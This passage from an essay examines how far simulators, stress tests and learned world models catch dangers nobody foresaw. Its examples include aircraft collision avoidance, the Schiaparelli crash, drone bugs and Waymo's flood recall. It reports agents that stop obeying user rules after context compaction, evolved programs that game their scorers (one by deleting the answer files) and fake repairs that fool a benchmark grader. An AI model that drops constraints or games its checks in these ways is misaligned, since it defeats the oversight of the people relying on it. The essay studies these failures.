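If Yue is right, the amount of mail determined whether her instruction remained in force, although nobody had designed the system to work that way. This case differs from the radio in that the trial ran on the real software, compaction included, but the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. That makes it a failure of coverage, like the case of the crouching worker in the warehouse. A single trial with a very large inbox might have exposed the problem, but more weeks with the same small one would not have.

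Experiments confirm that compaction can have this effect. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested agents built on seven language models. The agents received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then did a long stretch of routine work before receiving a request that would break the rule. No agent broke it with the full record in view. After compaction, agents broke it in 30 per cent of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 0 to 59 per cent.

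Chen also checked whether the length of the record caused the violations. One model always obeyed the rule when it worked from a long, uncompressed record. When it worked from a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60 per cent of the time. It obeyed again when Chen put the rule back into the summary. Chen had deliberately kept the summaries short, which made violations more common. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of runs with a violation rose from 7 to 28 per cent.

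Ordinary performance tests can miss the loss of rules during compaction, when a summary replaces an agent's earlier text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on tasks that take hours. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth. But among the models that compacted often enough to test, the two with the most room for text scored nearly the same whether compaction came early or late. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules existed only in the text that the summary replaced.

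In records of real users' sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries were about six times as likely to lose instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as to lose descriptions of what to build. They also cite an earlier experiment, mostly on smaller open models, in which constraints such as not deleting emails until the user confirms survived compaction only about 17 per cent of the time.

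### What four cases can prove

In all four cases, people included what they reasonably thought mattered, and the cause of the problem was something they had left out or, for the email agent, a condition the trial did not cover. The radio circuits still scored well, the fallout forecast showed the inhabited islands to be safe, and the email agent behaved properly for weeks. The problems appeared only in the real circuit, on the real islands and in the real inbox.

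*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that a calculated risk is the probability of an event given that the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all sound. Suppose that simulated runs put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simulator lacks an important cause, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the simulated figure. More runs would make the one in a billion estimate more precise but would not change the other two numbers.

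We cannot get those two numbers from the four cases, and a sceptic can fairly object that the cases are selected anecdotes, with no count of how many others they were selected from. Researchers write papers about a circuit that turns into a radio, but few would write about a simulator that left out the neighbouring computers and worked well anyway. Both circuit experiments also made side channels more likely than usual. As Thompson points out, engineers normally divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts can interact, so that a simple model of the system is accurate. Thompson and Layzell deliberately removed those restrictions.

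Castle Bravo shows another weakness of anecdotes, that a plausible explanation can outlast the evidence for it. The lithium account appeared in popular histories and internal Los Alamos documents. The first public explanation of the fallout, from the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was that the wind had shifted. Kunkle and Ristvet reject that explanation too, because the winds at the important heights differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error.

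The reply to the sceptic is that the cases show that such accidents can happen, not how often they do. A single one is enough to refute the claim that a system must be safe because it caused no harm in a simulator or a trial. But one accident isn't enough for designers to decide how much to spend on guarding against the next, which depends partly on how often such causes matter compared with ordinary faults. Researchers can measure how often a particular cause occurs once they know what to look for, as Chen did for rules lost in compaction. They can't run such an experiment for a cause that nobody has identified.

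## Can a simulator show its designers a danger they did not expect?

A hand-written simulator leaves out any cause that nobody has identified, but many dangers come from causes that designers know well. Suppose the designers program every robot in the invented warehouse to back away when a worker steps in front of it. They may never have imagined two robots backing away from two workers in the same narrow aisle and crushing a third person between them. But the program includes robots, people and collisions, so a run can produce this accident before anyone has thought of it. No run can produce the vapour from the punctured can or the behaviour of the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals, because each has an unmodelled cause.

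People who write a program's rules often don't know what the rules will lead to. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that for many programs, nobody can predict the result without running them. The number of combinations also makes outcomes hard to foresee. A simulated encounter that lasts 50 seconds and can go one of two ways each second has 2^50 possible histories, or about a quadrillion.

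### Surprises from known rules

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 accounts from researchers who use evolutionary search, the method that produced the radio circuit. In one, Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. In a simulator, they varied how often each foot touched the ground and searched for the fastest gait for each combination. The team assumed that the robot could not walk with all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

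Another account is closer to a safety problem. Researchers were searching for ways a robot arm could move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushing. The search found a fast sweep that hit the box at the right angle, forced the fingers apart and left the box firmly in their grip. An engineer who had locked a gripper as a precaution would want to know that the arm could still grasp a box this way.

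Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point when they were all out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite score. The reward did not depend directly on the boxes or ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. The hiders then learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

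The researchers believed this would be the last new strategy. The agents reached it after about 132 million games, which took 34 hours. After 380 million games, however, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything. In this case, longer training revealed something new because the simulator's rules had allowed it from the start.

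The ride was possible because the program let agents push themselves along even off the ground, and any box they gripped moved with them. A person standing on a crate can't move it this way, so the designers of a real play area could ignore the result. Baker and colleagues list it among the inaccuracies their agents exploited. The forced gripper may be a real danger, depending on how stiff the real machine's fingers are. Designers have to check each surprise against the real world, but pushing on a gripper's fingers is much easier than thinking of the problem unprompted.

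Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such surprises happen but not how often. They also warn of hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened overestimate how easily they could have predicted it. Elbow-walking, for example, now seems an obvious answer.

### Training a second agent to cause failures

Designers can search for surprises directly instead of waiting for one to turn up while an agent is learning something else. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) train a second agent to make a system fail. The system under test does not change, but the second agent controls the disturbances, which are the parts of the simulated surroundings that depend on chance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. At each time step, this agent picks a disturbance, the system responds, and the simulator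 computes the next state.

The simulator also gives the probability p of each disturbance, and the second agent receives log p as its reward for that step. The agent earns a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise loses d, a measure of how far the run was from a failure. This penalty lets the agent learn from near misses before it has caused any failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most probable one receives the highest reward. A failure that needs two independent disturbances, each with a probability of one in 100, has a probability of one in 10,000, so the agent will prefer a failure that needs only one disturbance with a probability of one in 1,000. Without this preference, the search could find mostly freak accidents that no system could prevent, such as an oncoming car that swerves across the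 road at the last moment.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The FAA was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

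The FAA supplied ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state the researchers could not access, so they could not save a run and restart it from the middle. Instead, the second agent chose the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same run, the agent could return to any earlier moment by replaying them, then try a different seed. It built a tree of these choices and returned most often to branches that had scored well, giving a bonus to those it had rarely tried.

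The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Ordinary random simulation, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none. The aircraft started on courses likely to bring them together and the second agent then steered them towards trouble, so these figures are not accident rates. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

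In one of the two-aircraft failures, the planes swapped heights during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react. ACAS X had told the pilot of the higher plane to climb, but by the time the pilot responded, that plane was the lower one, so it climbed towards the other.

Some of the failures with three aircraft came from a flaw in the design, which applied a sound rule for pairs to three aircraft at once. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs so that two of them do not both climb or both descend. When three meet, one usually gets contradictory messages from the other two and stays level while they pass above and below it. The search found encounters in which all three got contradictory messages. ACAS X then instructed them all to keep to the same vertical rate, and they closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation.

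The developers already knew about this problem when Lee and colleagues reported it, so it is not an example of a danger that nobody expected. But the search found it without being programmed to look for it, and the teams behind both ACAS X and TCAS were working to fix it.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the second agent for near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X. They found 28 among 27,000 simulated paths. With the roles reversed, they found 39 that happened only with TCAS. To avoid needless alarms, ACAS X warns pilots later, and in some encounters between fast-climbing or fast-descending planes, the later warning left too little time. Such a comparison can show designers a danger that an improvement has introduced, even when the average result is better.

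### Getting the search to the event

A search reveals a danger only if it reaches the dangerous event and the harm test then detects it. Reaching the event is difficult when there is no good measure of a near miss. For two planes, the distance between them is an obvious measure, but it is harder to say how close a warehouse robot came to trapping someone between two machines. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that without such a measure, the reward for probable disturbances can be misleading. An agent that has not yet caused a failure may learn to choose only ordinary disturbances and so never cause one.

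Koren and Kochenderfer replaced the usual learning method with the one from *Go-Explore*, which keeps an archive of the states it has reached and how to get back to each. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, then takes random actions from there and adds any new states to the archive. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. The best earlier learning methods averaged about 11,500 points without human demonstrations, and Go-Explore scored over 43,000. Koren and Kochenderfer showed that it could also find failures without being guided by a measure such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian, in scenarios where other methods had found none.

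The archive needs a rule for which states count as different. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers shrank each picture to 11 by 8 grey squares, and states that produced the same small picture shared one entry. The same rule failed in another game, Pitfall, where the search found no rewards, probably because many important states look almost identical. An archive of warehouse states that recorded only the robots' positions would store an aisle with a worker in it and an empty aisle as the same state. The search might then never return to the aisle with the worker and explore from there.

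Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failures, which helps engineers decide what to fix first. *Go-Explore* proposes collecting diverse simulated catastrophes, which would be more useful for training, because an agent that has seen only the likeliest kind of accident may not have learned to avoid the others. This was an idea for future work, and the paper's experiments searched for game rewards in a version of the games with no randomness. *Go-Explore* notes that under such conditions an agent could learn to run across a busy road by exploiting the exact timing of the cars. Many catastrophes collected this way could depend on equally unlikely timing.

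Designers can also guess where the danger lies and search there first. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, calculates how much a guess can help. If an agent exploring in simulation meets situations as often as they naturally occur, the number of trials it needs grows as the acceptable risk shrinks, and becomes enormous for rare disasters. If situations are sampled according to the guess instead, the number depends on how far the guess is from the truth. For the crouching worker, a guess that gives crouching a tenth of the runs would cut the average wait from 100,000 runs to ten.

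The guess must contain what the post calls a "grain of truth", meaning it can't understate any dangerous situation by more than a known factor. A guess that gives crouching no weight fails this condition. The post concedes that it may be very difficult to find a guess that meets the condition for every policy and situation.

Language models can now supply such guesses. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes tests of a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. One language model read descriptions of the robot, the room and the safety requirements, and proposed layouts likely to cause trouble. A second model criticised the proposals, and the first revised them. The simulator then ran each layout 50 times. If the robot did badly, for instance by completing no more than 45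 of the 50 runs, the first model wrote variations on that layout. Otherwise, the model had to propose a layout unlike its recent ones.

The robot completed about 80 per cent of its runs in randomly generated layouts and a smaller share in layouts proposed by the language models. It typically earned more reward in the proposed layouts than in the random ones, but it did very badly in a few of them. In the worst, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point led to 89 collisions in 50 runs. An engineer could have thought of that layout, so the result is better evidence that language models make the search easier than that they find dangers people cannot foresee. The whole system ran on one laptop.

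### Recognising harm that nobody listed

Even when a search reaches a disaster, the harm test may score it as a success. Lehman and colleagues recount how, in 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt found the error because the results were suspiciously good.

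Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case with programs that evolved to repair faulty software. The scoring program compared their output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted those files, which left the scoring program with nothing to compare, so it gave perfect marks to that program and all the others, although they were still broken. People discovered the deletion by inspecting the programs.

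Paul Christiano's framework, which *Online Learning 2* builds on, replaces a written list of harms with a judge. The judge looks at a transcript, a record of what the agent observed and did, and decides whether it is catastrophic. Transcripts can come from a simulator or from someone's imagination, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. Once the agent is acting for real, it has no time to consult the judge.

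In principle, the designers could run the agent in every possible environment. Whenever the judge finds a transcript catastrophic, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. If the agent is a competent learner and some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment, this process eventually produces a safe agent. In practice, there are far too many environments to test. A second agent therefore acts as the environment and earns a reward of 1 each time it produces a transcript that the judge finds catastrophic. This is close to adaptive stress testing, except that a judge replaces the fixed definition of failure.

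With a good enough judge, designers can train against a harm they did not foresee, as long as they recognise it when they see it. For example, someone who watched a replay of the warehouse robot crushing the medicine parcel would see the flattened box and could ask what might have been inside.

The judge has to assess the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. Otherwise, the second agent could win every time by dropping a meteorite on the warehouse, which no policy could prevent. A transcript therefore counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in response to observations plausible enough that it should have coped with them. A judge who dismisses a strange but possible situation as implausible removes it from training.

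A human judge may also miss harm from a very capable agent, whose actions could look harmless and still be disastrous. Christiano proposes that the judge be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent being trained. With simpler agents, the difficulty is the number of runs. Hodge and colleagues ran 25,600 for each method they compared, and watching one minute of each run would take more than 400 hours per method. In practice, people have to use automatic scores to choose which runs to watch, and those scores measure only the harms that somebody thought to include.

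### The limits of the search

The search and the judge, however good, can work only with what the simulator can generate. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so no choice of seeds could produce a near-collision caused by a faulty radar reading or by a pilot who ignored ACAS X. Baker and colleagues likewise think that their hide-and-seek agents will probably not find a seventh strategy, because the rules allow only a limited range of behaviour. The same limit applies to a simulator learned from data, even though it may contain patterns that nobody wrote into it.

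Language models can describe many things that a given simulator leaves out, but their proposals have to be in a form the simulator accepts. Early attempts to turn written descriptions of crashes into simulated driving scenes produced syntax errors and inconsistent scenes, according to *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026). In its pipeline, the model writes in a special language for describing scenarios, and a program converts the result for the simulator. Hodge and colleagues let their models choose only the number, position, angle and size of the obstacles and the arrangement of the tiles. If a model's output included a new property, a checking program treated it as an error.

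A language model that had read about the bear repellent in New Jersey might well propose testing the warehouse robot with a leaking can. Parcels in the robot's simulator have no contents, so a similar checking program would reject the idea, and the designers would learn of the danger only if someone read the rejected proposals.

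## How many accidents does a coarse simulator catch?

A simulator that cannot represent a leaking can may still catch most of the other things that go wrong in a warehouse. In 2018, *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, by Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, found that most real faults in robot software were practical to reproduce in a simulator. The researchers had expected the opposite, and many engineers believed that such faults appear only when a real machine runs in the real world.

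### Old bugs in drone software

The researchers studied ArduPilot, a free autopilot program installed in more than a million vehicles. A script narrowed about 29,000 changes to the program to 333 whose programmers' notes suggested a bug fix. Two of the researchers then judged each change independently and an arbiter settled their disagreements, which left 228 bug fixes. They used the same process to label what it took to trigger each bug. The two labellers disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels.

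Only 10 of the 228 bugs needed physical hardware to appear, and four of those affected only the vehicle's lights and sounds. Thirteen appeared only when several events happened at once, and 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind or a person launching a plane by hand. At least 183 bugs, or 80 per cent, fell into none of these three groups. Eighty-one bugs appeared only under particular settings, but a simulator can try more settings through more runs without improving its physics.

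A coarse simulator can be good at catching accidents caused by software bugs because it imitates only the vehicle and its surroundings, while running the real autopilot program that contains the bugs. In one version of ArduPilot, a missing line of code let a command to release the parachute unlock a parked copter and spin one of its motors, which could injure someone standing beside the propeller. A tester can trigger this bug with two commands, without simulating wind, terrain or realistic camera images.

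*Can Robot Navigation Bugs Be Found In Simulation?* (Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2017) examined 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor robots and found that a low-fidelity simulation of the surroundings was enough to reproduce many of them. Timperley and colleagues also cite a study of 520 faults in the onboard software of 14 NASA missions. About 61 per cent of those faults did not depend on complex conditions such as timing, the order of operations or the surroundings, a much smaller majority than in ArduPilot.

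*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at ANYbotics, a Swiss company whose four-legged robot inspects industrial sites. The researchers gave the company's engineers a program that moves and resizes simulated obstacles until the robot gets into trouble. In 429 layouts generated to defeat one experimental navigation program, the robot reached its goal safely 40 per cent of the time with that program and 71 per cent with a newer one. The company then used the method for six months, and all eight engineers who answered a survey rated it effective or very effective at finding previously unknown failures.

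Only eight people judged the tool, all from the company that had adopted it, and five of them knew it only from presentations and discussions. The company kept the results of the six months confidential. The simulated obstacles never moved, so the tests could not include a person stepping into the robot's path. During the same period, field tests of the company's released software revealed two new types of failure, and the developers asked for simulated tests aimed at them only after that.

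### Reproducing a bug and finding one

Timperley and colleagues asked whether a simulator could reproduce known bugs. Finding an unknown bug is harder, because someone has to run the right test without knowing what to look for. They labelled most bugs by reading the notes and the code, and ran the faulty version only in some cases. For many bugs, they could not tell whether people had first noticed them in a simulator or in the field. Their study therefore estimates the share of bugs that a simulator could have caught, but doesn't show how many were actually caught that way.

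The 228 bugs also include only those that somebody found and fixed. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may be overrepresented because they are easier to report and fix. Developers are unlikely to find and fix a fault that appears once in 10,000 flights and leaves only wreckage as evidence.

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) came closer to measuring what a simulator catches. They added small patches of noise to the camera images of a simulated rover steered by a neural network, then repeated a selection of the tests on the real rover. When a patch made the simulated rover fail, the real one also failed in 95 per cent of cases. But only 67 per cent of the real rover's failures came from patches that had also made the simulated one fail.

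Both figures depend on which tests the researchers chose to repeat, and a rover in ordinary use seldom encounters noise designed to confuse it. Still, the figures suggest that a failure in simulation is good evidence of a real problem, while a pass is much weaker evidence of safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that program robots, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the real robot.

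A harm test can also miss a bug that the simulator reproduces. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) collects 33 real bugs in robot navigation software to test whether language models can repair them. Each bug visibly changes how a simulated robot behaves. To check the scoring, Tuzikov wrote fake repairs for 11 of the bugs that hid the failure without fixing its cause. The scoring rule accepted all 11. A stricter statistical comparison of the same runs rejected four of the fake repairs and none of five correct ones. An even stricter comparison rejected seven fake repairs, but also one correct one. If a fake repair and a real one produce identical measurements, no rule based on those measurements can separate them, however many runs are used.

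Most of this evidence concerns software that people wrote by hand. A policy learned in a simulator may do worse, because training can exploit the simulator's errors, whereas nothing about how programmers wrote ArduPilot favored mistakes the simulator would miss.

### The Schiaparelli crash

Timperley and colleagues give the crash of a Mars lander as an example of why simulation testing matters. They put the cost at about $350 million and point out that investigators later recreated the crash in simulation. The lander, Schiaparelli, was part of the European Space Agency's (ESA) ExoMars programme and hit the ground at about 150 metres a second on 19 October 2016. About a month later, ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reported that investigators had reproduced the crash. Those simulations began with the faulty information already in the navigation system, so they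 showed how the lander had responded to it but not why the information was wrong.

The inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen 2017), explains how the software's estimate of the lander's orientation went wrong. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and made the lander swing faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag to signal that it had reached its limit. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted about a second. During that second, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was swinging back and forth. By the end, the estimate was off by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

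The software calculated height by multiplying the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a lander 3.7 kilometres up would appear to be about 3.6 kilometres underground. The software released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters for three seconds and switched them off, and the lander fell the rest of the way. If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, an error growing at the same rate would have reached only two or three degrees. Tolker-Nielsen concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded in that case.

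Before the flight, ESA relied on a single simulator to check that the whole descent would work. Engineers ran it many times with random variations in wind, air density and other conditions. But the simulator's parachute model left out the rapid changes in a canopy's area at supersonic speed, and the inquiry found that these alone could explain the violent swinging. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a more detailed model, and the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of runs. NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier missions also showed that such swinging should be expected, so it was not an unknown unknown.

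Before the flight, some runs of ESA's own simulator had shown that the lander might rotate at more than 150 degrees a second. But nobody explored what would happen if several conditions were at their worst together, because the engineers did not regard an overloaded sensor as "a feared event".

A real-world test might not have done better. ESA had cancelled a plan to drop the lander from high altitude on Earth, but that drop would have been slower than sound, and the inquiry concluded that it would not have revealed the problem. In this case, a better simulator might have been the best available protection.

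Timperley and colleagues labelled their faults in hindsight. A researcher who labelled the Schiaparelli fault the same way could correctly record that a simulator can reproduce it, and it would count as a success for simulation even though ESA had lost the lander.

### Counting harm instead of bugs

In a list of bugs, the Schiaparelli fault would also count as one entry, the same as a wrong warning light on a drone. Suppose testers using a simulator catch all 218 ArduPilot bugs that do not need physical hardware and miss the other 10. Suppose also that each of the 218 would have caused one unit of harm over the life of the product, and each of the 10 would have caused 1,000. The harm figures here are invented. The simulator then removes 96 per cent of the bugs but only 218 of 10,218 units of harm, or about 2 per cent.

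If an uncatchable bug costs k times as much as a catchable one, the share of harm removed is

218/(218 + 10k).

At k = 1, the simulator catches 96 per cent of accidents. This share falls to 50 per cent when k is about 22. If a simulator catches only two thirds of the bugs, as Sohail and colleagues' rover tests might suggest, the share falls to 50 per cent when k is 2. So the value of a coarse simulator depends heavily on k, which can't be worked out from a count of bugs.

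The real 10 give no reason to think that k is 1,000. Four affected lights and sounds, five were in device-specific code, and one appeared only on hardware with little memory. Timperley and colleagues cite a study by Cotroneo and colleagues of open-source software outside robotics, which found no link between how complicated a bug's trigger was and how severe the developers considered the bug. If the same holds for robots, k is close to 1 and the share of bugs is a fair guide to the share of harm.

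There is some evidence that it does not hold for drones. In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed bug reports for ArduPilot and PX4, another autopilot program, and sorted 215 bugs by cause and consequence. Logic errors made up 68 per cent, and most of them had no symptoms. Bugs in how the program handled a failed sensor made up only 20 per cent of the total but 40 per cent of those that caused a crash, so they were about 2.7 times as likely as other bugs to cause one.

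In a simulator whose sensors never fail, testers could therefore catch at most 80 per cent of these bugs and 60 per cent of the crash-causing ones. The gap between those percentages is much smaller than with the invented costs, but it might widen if the data distinguished crashes by the harm they did, such as a broken propeller or an injured bystander.

Testers can narrow the gap by making simulated sensors fail. In one ArduPilot bug, a drone that lost its motion sensors less than two metres above the ground would try to fly home by satellite navigation, which is too imprecise at that height, and crash. Taylor and colleagues wrote a program that disables sensors around the moments when a drone changes from one phase of flight to the next, such as from landing to shutting down. It found 10 bugs that could endanger a flight, two of which the developers had confirmed. Because nobody knew of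 these bugs beforehand, they are stronger evidence for simulation than old bugs are.

But the program's designers had to choose which failures to simulate, and they modelled only sensors that stop working and report that they have failed. Schiaparelli's sensor kept working and reported that it had reached its limit, so the same kind of test would not have included what went wrong on Mars.

### What the saved time is worth

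People who favour coarse simulators can reasonably object that the calculation of harm assumes testers do nothing about the 10 most harmful bugs after dealing with the other 218. In practice, fewer common faults leave more time for rare ones. This helps because a team can run only a limited number of physical tests in a day, as *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, notes.

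Common faults can also hide rare ones. Suppose the warehouse robot has a dangerous fault that appears only after six hours of continuous work, and ordinary bugs stop it at random about once an hour. The chance that it runs for six hours without a stop is about one in 400, so field testers will hardly ever see the dangerous fault. If a simulator helps the designers remove 96 per cent of the ordinary stops, the chance rises to about 79 per cent. The simulator can therefore help testers find the dangerous fault even if it does not contain that fault.

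Many developers already use simulators as a first filter. Afzal, Katz and colleagues report in *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* that 84 per cent of the 82 robotics developers surveyed in November 2019 had used simulation for testing, including quick checks before putting software on a real robot. Most of the ANYbotics engineers surveyed by Khatiri and colleagues found simulated tests very valuable for deciding what to test physically. Khatiri and colleagues recommend using simulation to find broad flaws in navigation and saving physical tests for situations where the robot may misperceive its surroundings.

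This benefit depends on how the designers use the time, and a reassuring simulator can also distract them from a danger. At ESA, simulated descents helped to set the safety margins, and because the expected rotation was well below the sensor's limit, nobody planned for an overload. Money was short and the launch date was hard to move, which, according to Tolker-Nielsen, encouraged shortcuts in the systems for detecting failures and recovering from them. At ANYbotics, all eight engineers surveyed agreed that the simulated tests had increased their confidence in the robot. That confidence is useful if the robot's safety has improved as much, but the survey did not measure whether it had.

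Better records could settle much of the disagreement. For each fault, a company would need to record whether its simulator had exposed it before release, whether the simulator could reproduce it afterwards, how often it occurred per hour of use and how much harm it did. Whoever judges whether a simulator could have caught a fault should not know how severe it was, because hindsight might affect their answer. Timperley and colleagues have no data on severity, and Taylor and colleagues do not report which bugs simulation had caught before release. Sohail and colleagues compared simulated predictions with real failures, but only for one rover and one type of disturbance.

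The records would also have to cover many products. If one in 100 of the faults that a simulator misses is catastrophic, a sample of 10 missed faults has a 90 per cent chance of containing no catastrophic ones. Anyone who estimated k from a sample without any would conclude that the missed faults were mild.

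## Do learned world models contain more than their designers thought of?

ESA's simulator left out the rapid changes in a parachute's area at supersonic speed, and running it more times could not have revealed them. A world model is a simulator learned from data instead of written rule by rule. Engineers train a neural network on recordings to predict what follows an action, and the network learns any regularity that improves its predictions. If the recordings include enough supersonic parachutes, the model may reproduce their behaviour even if no engineer thought about it.

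A world model gives a probability P(o | h, a), where h is everything observed and done so far, a is the agent's next action, and o is a possible next observation, such as a frame of video. Training raises the probability of what came next in the recordings. In the hand-written warehouse program, the probability that a squeezed parcel releases gas is zero. A model trained on a broad collection of videos, a few of which show cans bursting, can give that event a small positive probability. It can also give some probability to things that never happen.

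A very small probability is much better than zero. In the warehouse example, one hard grip in a million released gas. Suppose a learned model understates this a hundredfold, at one in 100 million. An agent that practises 100 million hard grips in the model has a 63 per cent chance of encountering at least one release. But if each grip takes eight seconds of simulated video, that practice would require about 25 years of footage.

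A hand-written simulator is easier to check than a learned one. The warehouse designers can find the friction coefficient in their code and compare it with the real floor, but a video model has no line of code for friction. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and how well it generalises from them. The paper also warns that realistic images can hide errors in cause and effect.

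### Waymo's flooded street

In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, announced the Waymo World Model. According to Waymo, most driving simulation models learn only from data that a company's own cars collect, so they are limited to what those cars have encountered. Waymo started instead from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Further training taught the model to produce what Waymo's sensors would record, including cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

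Engineers can change how the car drives in the learned model, for example to test whether a car that gave way on a recorded trip could safely have gone ahead. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the new route strays too far from the old one, because the cameras never recorded the views along it. The learned model fills in those missing views. Engineers can also rearrange the road layout, the traffic signals and the other road users, or set the weather, the time of day or an entire scene by describing it in words.

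The model can therefore produce situations that Waymo's cars never observed. The company's examples include a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. The model generates details that a team writing a simulator by hand might never have taken the time to program, such as how a floating sofa looks to a lidar sensor. But somebody at Waymo had to ask for the flood, so the model was adding detail to a danger that people had already thought of.

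The details that make a flood look real also differ from those that make it dangerous. A two-tonne car with a floor area of eight square metres begins to float when the water rises about 25 centimetres above its underside, if little has leaked in, because it then displaces two tonnes of water. Muddy water can look the same from above whether it is 10 or 60 centimetres deep. A world model could render the surface perfectly and still let the car drive through as if the road were merely wet, and an agent that practised there would learn that floods are passable. Waymo's announcement included examples of what the model can generate but no measurements of how well its predictions match real outcomes.

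Two months later, on 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Navarro and Clayton reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, any of which might slow down but not stop when it detected such water on faster roads.

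So the car recognised the hazard and then responded badly. The Next Web attributed the bad response to a decision system that did not force the car to stop for water in its path, but Waymo gave no cause in its filing.

The public record does not show what Waymo had simulated before the accident. Its engineers may never have tried a flood on a fast road, or they may have tried one with the wrong physics. They may have counted slow driving through water as acceptable, or found the problem but not yet fixed it. It is also unclear how much the new world model had contributed to the software in that car. The accident therefore shows that a company's ability to render a hazard does not ensure that its cars will behave safely in one, but it is not evidence that the world model failed.

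As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely, which did not depend on the cars making better decisions. On 20 May a storm flooded parts of Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued its alert, and another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. The company then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Service in San Antonio had been paused since late April.

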